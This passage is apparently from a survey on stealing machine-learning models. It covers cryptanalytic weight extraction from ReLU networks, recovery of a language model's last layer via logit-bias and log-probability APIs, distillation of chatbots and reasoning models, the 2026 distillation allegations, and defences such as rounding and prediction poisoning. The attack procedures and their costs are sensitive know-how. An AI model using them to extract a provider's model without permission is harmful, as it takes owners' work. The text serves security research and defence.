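| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 100,000 parameters, at most four neurons | Yes |
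| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 935,370 parameters, four hidden layers | No, found signs using internal states |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw values | 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers of eight | Yes, for most of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 14,000 parameters, six hidden layers of 16 | Yes |

A network's parameter count also doesn't show how much of the network is easy to recover. In the 935,370-parameter network, 84% of the parameters are in the first layer, whose inputs the attacker controls directly. Liu and colleagues add that the network's fourth layer is much narrower than its third, which avoids the problems they found in other deep networks.

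### Unknown architectures and other activation functions

All the attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and their widths. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for ReLU networks that return raw outputs. Their attack tries increasing widths for each layer and looks for signs that the guess is right.

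Suppose a layer has 16 neurons and the attacker guesses 20. Four of the guessed neurons don't exist, so neurons in the next layer can't depend on them. The next layer's signatures then end in exactly four zeros, which reveals the true width. In another test, which uses sign recovery, exactly one of two pairs of chosen inputs gives equal outputs if the guess is right, and neither does if it is too small. Shen and colleagues ran complete attacks on a range of deep networks, including some whose layers were wider than their inputs, so keeping the architecture secret isn't a reliable defence.

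The activation function needs sharp bends, but it doesn't have to be ReLU. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their method to extend to leaky ReLU, which scales down negative values instead of setting them to zero. The method can't be used on a sigmoid, which curves smoothly and has no critical points. Shen and colleagues cite work that also covers PReLU (a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative values is learned during training), max pooling and other non-linear functions.

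### What the attacks assume

Apart from knowledge of the architecture, the attacks generally need:

- fully connected ReLU layers
- freedom to submit any list of real numbers as an input
- outputs calculated with high precision, usually in 64-bit arithmetic
- raw outputs, except in the attacks designed for labels.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or repeated, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attack applies to it unchanged. They also say that softmax probabilities can replace raw outputs. But their analysis excludes skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and are a standard part of image classifiers such as ResNet.

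Choosing inputs freely is harder. An image service that accepts ordinary 8-bit files allows only 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest step is about 0.4% of the range. That is too coarse to place an input precisely on a bend or move it a tiny distance to either side. If the service resizes the image first, the attacker has even less control over what reaches the model.

Low precision can hide a bend completely. Suppose the output is near 10, and a small step across a bend puts it 0.006 away from where a straight line would. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 10 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can remove the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic they are about 0.000001 apart, so the attacker can still measure the difference.

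*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using all of a network's outputs. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the logits change in proportion to the same weight vector. A ten-class network therefore gives ten noisy measurements of each signature for the same number of queries. Combining them made the recovered parameters more accurate, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic. Some of the paper's further refinements could make the results worse at lower precision, because the attacker could no longer reliably tell whether two inputs were in the same region.

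Large language models don't meet several of these conditions. They accept text instead of arbitrary numbers, and their attention layers aren't piecewise linear. But their last layer is usually a matrix multiplication, which an attacker can study without finding any bends.

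## Recovering the last layer of a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its inner layers turn the text so far into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, to give every token a logit:

z = Wg.

The vocabulary size, l, is normally much larger than the length of the hidden vector, h. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192, so 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 scores. The score vectors for all possible prompts lie in an h-dimensional subspace, whatever the inner layers do. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

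### A vocabulary of five tokens

Suppose that a model has five tokens and a hidden size of two, and that prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1):

| Token | Row of W | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| hid | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

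The scores for C are twice those for B minus those for A. Any other prompt's scores are also some combination of A's and B's, and an attacker can find the combination without knowing W or the hidden vectors. For C, the first two scores, 3 and 1, are enough to work out the multipliers, −1 for A and 2 for B, which then give the other three scores.

The attacker can also use the scores for A and B as the two columns of a matrix W̃. This matrix equals WG rather than W, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1). A model that used W̃ with the hidden vector G⁻¹g would give the same scores.

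### From scores to weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this structure to attack commercial models. Their general procedure is:

1. Collect the score vectors for more than h different prompts and put them in a matrix Q.
2. Compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions.
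3. Sort the singular values and find where they drop most sharply. The number of values before the drop is h.
4. Use the corresponding directions to construct W̃ = WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

In exact arithmetic, all singular values after the first h would be zero. Rounding errors make them slightly larger, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values instead.

On six open models, the method gave the exact hidden size for three, a size one too low for two, and 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small. The researchers found that GPT-2 Small uses only 757 of its dimensions. To check the weights, they chose the matrix G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one. The remaining root-mean-square error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

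The method works almost unchanged on log-probabilities. For each output, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that this shift adds at most one dimension to the space the outputs span. Subtracting each output vector's average removes that dimension.

### Rebuilding the scores from a restricted API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete score vectors. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers choose up to 300 tokens and add a number from −100 to 100, called a logit bias, to each token's logit. Customers use this setting to ban words or keep answers in a required format.

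A large enough bias also brings an unlikely token into the top five. The attacker knows the size of the bias and can correct for it, so repeated queries eventually reveal every token's score relative to the others. The most precise version took a quarter of a query per token, or 25,000 queries for one prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000. Finding only the hidden size, h, takes fewer queries because scores for slightly more than h tokens are enough.

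The attack still works when the API hides probabilities, as long as it keeps the bias setting. An attacker can find the gap between two tokens' scores by measuring how much bias it takes to change the model's chosen token. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per token, about 15 times as many as the attack that uses probabilities, and was somewhat less precise.

### Five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

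| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the researchers also confirmed that the recovered weights nearly matched the real ones, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. They then deleted the data.

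The paper's text claims that the attack recovered the full layer of all five models. But according to the notes to its results, the researchers didn't run that attack on three of them, to protect the weights. The evidence for recovering a complete layer from a commercial service therefore comes from two models, both of which OpenAI has since deprecated. The paper also describes Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports no results for it.

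### What the providers changed

According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the providers that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

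Both companies restricted queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't exposed to the attack.

### Identifying a model by its subspace

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They focused more on what customers could learn about the services they paid for.

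The subspace identifies the model because two models almost never share one. In the five-token example, scores of (3, 1, 4, 5, 0) can't have come from the model, since any vector it produces that starts with 3 and 1 must end with −1. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, an open model whose developers published versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted that version's subspace and no other, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it.

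A customer could use the recovered subspace to detect unannounced changes to the model. If the outputs change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden instruction or retrained some of the inner layers. If the subspace changes too, the last layer is different. The same test could expose a company selling access to someone else's open model, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

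Knowing the subspace also reduces the number of queries needed for later outputs, because h scores determine all l, just as two scores determined the other three in the example. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the researchers estimated that a full output would take about 800 queries instead of at least 20,000.

Their estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's size is less certain. They collected nearly 6,000 of its outputs in February 2024, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and about 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. The tradition is weak evidence, since neither babbage-002's size (1,536) nor GPT-2 XL's (1,600) is a power of two. Their suggestion that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time depends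 on the same guess.

### Narrowing down the unknown matrix

An attacker can narrow down G using the model's normalisation step, which sets the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. The hidden vectors therefore lie on a sphere, up to a learned rescaling, and the last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting an ellipsoid to the scores would remove about half of the h² unknowns in G.

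In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) accurately recovered the last layer of a model with a million parameters and a hidden size (h) of 64. Larger models are much harder because the number of outputs needed grows with h² and the computing time with h⁶. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extrapolated from timings on small ellipsoids that the calculation for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against relying on that figure.

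Carlini and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might be able to pick out the real W from all the matrices WG. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and only the real W would consist entirely of permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but may not be hard for every model.

### Extraction from rankings and chosen tokens

Two papers from 2026 recover the layer from less informative answers. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) consider an API that lists tokens in order of probability without giving the probabilities. Across many prompts, two tokens with similar rows in W tend to move up and down the list together, and these correlations approximately reveal the subspace. The method assumes that hidden vectors roughly follow a normal distribution and that every token's score varies by about the same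 amount.

It recovered an approximation of Pythia 70M's last layer, but only from very long lists. With fewer than roughly 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens in the lists, the result was less similar to the target's layer than the layer of a sister model trained on slightly different data. A service that returns only a short list of top tokens is therefore safe from this attack, unless it lets customers ban tokens, which indirectly exposes its full rankings. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens because they believed this would prevent extraction.

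*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack using only the chosen tokens and a logit bias. Earlier attacks recovered W only with its average row subtracted, because probabilities reveal only the differences between logits. Chen and Gong also recovered the average row, by exploiting rounding. Computers store numbers just above 32 with half the precision of numbers just below it, and the same applies at every power of two. The result of adding a bias therefore depends slightly on the logit's absolute size, which sometimes changes which token is chosen.

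They extracted the complete last layer of TinyStories-260K, which has 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, again up to an unknown G. The error was about 0.000001 or less on rows they hadn't used for alignment. The smaller extractions took about 1.4 million answers, or about 42 for each of the layer's 32,768 weights. They also recovered individual logits from the larger Qwen3-0.6B through three widely used serving programs. They ran all of this on servers they controlled, and the proof requires a repeated query to return exactly the same scores, which may not happen on a commercial service.

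### Which services still return probabilities

Most commercial APIs now seem to withhold token probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major provider that still allowed access to them, and only for a few models, through workarounds. They thought users could still obtain any token's probability there by using the logit bias. In their 2026 paper, they describe such access as increasingly rare.

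The 2025 description may be too narrow. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 as well as from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and could tell from 20 of them which number format a model used for its logits. In an April 2026 personal post, *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman reports that OpenAI's API returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position, from a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens. None of these sources is a systematic survey of the market.

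Customers of a service that withholds log-probabilities also lose a cheap way to check whether the provider has changed a model without notice. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs only one output token per request, but the API must return that token's log-probability.

### What one layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, W contains about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. The attack also can't continue to earlier layers, as the attacks on ReLU networks do. It depends on the last step being linear, and a single non-linear step before that blocks it.

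The attacker also can't use the stolen layer to answer prompts. In the five-token example, the attacker knows that every score vector is a mixture of those for A and B, but can't predict the mixture for a new prompt because the inner layers calculate it and the attacker has learned nothing about their weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds similar regularities in logits over whole sequences of tokens, but these describe the model's behaviour rather than the weights of another layer.

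The attacker mainly learns the model's hidden size, which companies had kept secret and which often indicates how large the whole model is. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences, but consider it significant that anyone could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model at all. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the benefits of auditing outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. Neither group obtained a working copy of a model. To get one, an attacker would have to train another model on the target's generated text.

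## Copying a language model's behaviour from its answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Owners use it to make smaller versions of their own networks, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner hasn't agreed to it. The teacher is then called the target model, and the student is called the surrogate. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, generally prohibits customers from using the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop competing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

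An owner distilling its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for every token, while an outsider usually sees only the text.

### How much a written answer contains

A student learns from a teacher's answer by predicting each token from those before it. If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, …, y_T, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Every token therefore works like a class label, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

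A token, like a class label, carries less information the easier it is to predict. A token that the student already gave a probability of 90% carries 0.15 bits, and one that it gave 1% carries 6.6 bits. An answer with 450 tokens at 90% and 50 at 1% carries about 400 bits, whereas a label from a two-class classifier carries at most one.

Many recent models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, and the question is how far he has driven in nine years. The answer alone, 999,000, reveals little about the method. The trace shows that a year contains three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year, and then multiplies this by nine. A student model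 trained on such traces can learn to apply the same steps to other numbers.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on full traces with students trained only on final answers. The students had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the tests were GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems:

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
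|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

These gaps probably exaggerate how much the students learned from the teacher. A student trained on bare answers also learns to answer immediately, so it loses the benefit of working in steps during the test. With full traces, the Qwen student scored far higher than the larger Llama despite being half its size, so much of the result must depend on what the student could do before this training.

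Traces also helped less on hard problems. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the reasoning text that commercial frontier models returned, which providers often shorten to a summary. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K was between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. On MATH, which is harder, it was between 12% and 16%, compared with 11.25%.

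A model can benefit from another model's trace without being trained on it. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models that read another model's complete trace for a problem came close to that model's accuracy. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 3.63 points on logic puzzles. But a complete trace often contains the answer or nearly reaches it, so this experiment doesn't show that the model reading it could solve a new problem.

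### Copying BERT with nonsense

Early attacks on language models copied classifiers rather than text generators. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked models built on BERT, a public network that turns text into vectors. The owner of such a model adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the combined network on a particular task. The attacker starts from the same BERT but has none of the owner's training data.

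The attacker made queries by drawing words at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary. One query to a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program", and the model rated it 76.54% negative. Tasks with two related inputs, such as question answering, needed a little more structure. The attacker built each question from words in the nonsense passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark.

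Krishna and colleagues also tried real text from Wikipedia, though the questions about it were still nonsense. In the main experiment, they sent as many queries as the owner had training examples:

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
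| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The third row gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The result for yes-or-no questions is weaker than it looks because always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, the copy reached 72.7%.

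When the API returned labels without probabilities, the accuracy of the copies trained on Wikipedia text fell by less than one percentage point on all three classification tasks.

The copies were not functionally equivalent to their targets. On new random-word queries like those used in training, the question-answering copy agreed with its target at only 50.5 F1. Five targets that differed only in the randomness of their training agreed with one another at 41.2 F1 on random words, compared with 90.4 on real questions. Many answers to random words were therefore specific to one target, yet they still taught the copy to answer real questions, probably because the copy already had BERT's knowledge of language and only had to learn the task. Krishna and colleagues found that extraction was easier when the attacker started from a pretrained model.

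### Copying translation systems

A translation system returns a whole sentence, so each query gives a surrogate much more to learn from. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent sentences to a target system and trained a surrogate on its translations, without seeing any probabilities. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation.

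They first attacked a German-to-English system of their own, which scored 34.6. A copy with the same architecture, trained on the same source sentences, scored 34.4. Another, with a different architecture and three times as many sentences from an unrelated source, scored 33.8. To measure fidelity, they calculated BLEU between each copy's translations and the target's. It ranged from 63.2 to 69.7, while two systems trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. The copies had therefore learned some of the target's particular word choices.

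They then copied commercial English-to-German systems, using about 4.5 million sentences:

| Service | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 |

Their lowest estimate for the cost of the data was $10. The clearest evidence that the copy had learned its ability from the target came from Nepali, which had little human-translated text available. Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.1 and the copy scored 22.0, while the best public system scored 15.1.

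A copy sometimes learned faster from its target's translations than the target had learned from human ones. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because machine translations are simpler and more regular. They also used the copies to find inputs that the real services mistranslated. For example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a call for help made Google's system output "22°C".

### Imitating ChatGPT's style

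Users expect a chatbot to do many tasks besides translation, such as writing code, recalling facts and solving problems. In 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using surrogates of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

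The broad collection of examples required no queries to ChatGPT, because its users had already posted many conversations online. It combined about 50,000 of these shared dialogues with 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. The surrogates' training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 paid raters compared the surrogates' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best surrogate's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the surrogates scored no higher than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes lower. Starting from a larger model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

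Style had probably swayed the raters. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, both ChatGPT and a surrogate produced a confident introduction followed by a tidy list of differences. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct, but the surrogate's was wrong throughout. Tone and layout are similar in every answer, so a surrogate's training data contains thousands of examples of them, while a particular fact may appear once or never.

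Imitation worked much better when the attacker wanted only one ability. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same style. Training on these brought a surrogate close to ChatGPT's accuracy on factual questions of that kind. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) consider narrow distillation the more realistic threat, because copying general behaviour takes a much larger and more varied set of answers.

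### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Reasoning traces made narrow distillation more effective. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and recorded the traces and answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then reduced the collection to 1,000 examples:

1. Remove questions with API errors or formatting problems.
2. Remove questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer.
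3. Draw questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Muennighoff and colleagues compared it with other models of that size, and with its teacher, on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
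|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | None | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | – | 60.0% | Not tested |

Part of s1's gain didn't come from the teacher. The researchers made s1 reason for longer by stopping it from ending its reasoning trace and inserting the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work.

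AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so s1's improvement from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The figures still suggest diminishing returns from adding examples. DeepSeek used about 47 times as many examples as Bespoke, with traces from the same teacher, but its model solved only three more problems.

The 1,000 examples probably taught the student little new mathematics, especially as an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's answers correct. They more likely taught it to work at length and check itself, using knowledge from its original training. This fits the finding by Gudibande and colleagues that the starting model limited what imitation could achieve, although their students were weaker and their data covered many tasks rather than concentrating on worked solutions.

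The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000, while 1,000 chosen at random did much worse. The teacher matters too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that students trained on 100,000 of its own model's traces did better than students trained on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1, although this is the developers' assessment of their own model. Both results suggest that the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much ability a student gained.

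### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, three American developers publicly reported attempts to distil their models without permission. In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also alleged in the letter that Chinese developers now combined distilled answers with data cleaning and reinforcement learning, instead of only collecting reasoning traces. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

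On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It alleged that they mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, where a student model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can therefore learn from a teacher's judgements without imitating its text.

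Anthropic later accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba and Zhipu, which is known abroad as Z.ai. These are the counts from its February statement and from the later report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 |
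| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on 12 October Anthropic alleged that Z.ai had distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CAISSI, a US government centre, had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable at cybersecurity of the models whose weights anyone can download. That evaluation did not measure how the model learned those skills.

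At the end of October, the news site The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK notes that none of the three companies had confirmed the report.

### The replies

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about the October accusation. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by June, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime,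 called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven laboratories.

China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American allegations as groundless on 9 September, after several US agencies had issued a joint advisory on distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the US of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

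Critics elsewhere have also pointed to the American laboratories' own use of other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Computer Weekly asked the three American companies how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies, and none of them answered.

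A US company may also have trained on the output of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines generated some of its early training data with other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These criticisms are about whether the American companies are being consistent, and they don't contradict the traffic counts.

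### What the traffic counts leave open

The published evidence is mainly the providers' own counts. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. But outsiders can't check the attributions because no one has independently published the server logs or account records.

If the counts are right, the accused companies obtained a large number of answers, but the counts don't show how many of those answers went into training. Anthropic alleges, for instance, that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Such exchanges can be useful to a company even if it never trains a model on them.

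The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability was gained. DeepSeek's total of 150,000 was the smallest in February, but it was 150 times the number of examples Muennighoff and colleagues used. DeepSeek's exchanges could have improved a narrow skill considerably if they contained well-chosen reasoning traces. Millions of repetitive or easy exchanges might have added very little.

Anthropic nevertheless says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a law and policy site, concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Both rely on the reported campaigns, but neither measures how those campaigns affected a finished model. A White House memo from April is more cautious about what the copies can do. According to ASIS International, it warned that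 distillation could produce models that appear comparable on selected benchmarks, which is closer to what Gudibande and colleagues found.

A rival model's strong reasoning isn't proof of distillation either, since laboratories can also develop reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Similar wording is also weak evidence, because models may learn it from AI-written text that other people posted online. As with image classifiers, the direct test is to compare models trained with and without the target's answers, but only the accused companies have the data and unfinished models to run it.

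## Defences that change the API's answers

An owner can make extraction harder by having the API return less information or deliberately return slightly wrong answers. Either change also affects paying customers, so the owner has to weigh the harm to them against the added difficulty for the attacker.

Rejecting partial queries stops an attacker from isolating one coefficient at a time or stopping partway down a decision tree. Withholding confidence values is a stronger defence, but attacks using only labels still copied small models with roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries. For deep networks, withholding these values helps mainly when there are many classes.

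### Fewer decimal places

A service can also return rounded confidence values. In the earlier logistic regression example, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, if the API rounds its three answers to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker recovers w ≈ (1.95, −0.98) and β ≈ 0.49. The recovered decision boundary is almost the same as the true one, crossing the axes at −0.251 and 0.500 instead of −0.25 and 0.5.

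An attacker can reduce the rounding error by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5. Rounding to two decimals changes the logit by at most 0.02 there, but by up to 0.7 when the reported probability is 0.99. The attacker can also eliminate the error by searching for the input at which the reported probability changes from 0.62 to 0.63. The true probability there is 0.625, so the logit is 0.511, and about 20 bisection steps locate that input to within a millionth of the starting interval. Each exact equation then takes about 20 queries instead of one.

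In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks with rounded confidence scores. On softmax models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the equation-solving attack, but it remained far more accurate than retraining on labels alone with the same number of queries.

Rounding protected some decision trees better because it makes different leaves look identical. Rounding confidences to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but the attack on the IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance trees worked as well as before until the service rounded to two decimals. Rounding the confidences did nothing for regression trees, whose predicted numbers already identify each leaf. An owner could round the predictions too, but that would make the numbers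 customers pay for less precise.

Few customers need a fifth decimal place, so rounding does little harm to honest users. It is most effective against attacks that measure tiny changes in the output, such as those that search for the points where a ReLU network's slope changes abruptly.

### Poisoning the surrogate's training

Some defences change the probabilities but always leave the most likely class on top. One of them, the reverse sigmoid, makes the other classes harder to tell apart. Honest users still get the right label, but so does the attacker, who can ignore the probabilities and train the surrogate on the labels alone. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested this attack on CIFAR-10 in *Prediction Poisoning*, and the surrogate recovered up to the full accuracy it reached without the defence.

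Their own defence, prediction poisoning, can change the label as well. It exploits the fact that an attacker trains on the answers while an honest user only reads them. Write y for the target's true probabilities and ỹ for the ones it returns. In each training step, the surrogate's parameters move in a direction Gᵀy, where row k of the matrix G shows how to change the parameters to make class k more likely. The defence tries to turn this direction as far as possible:

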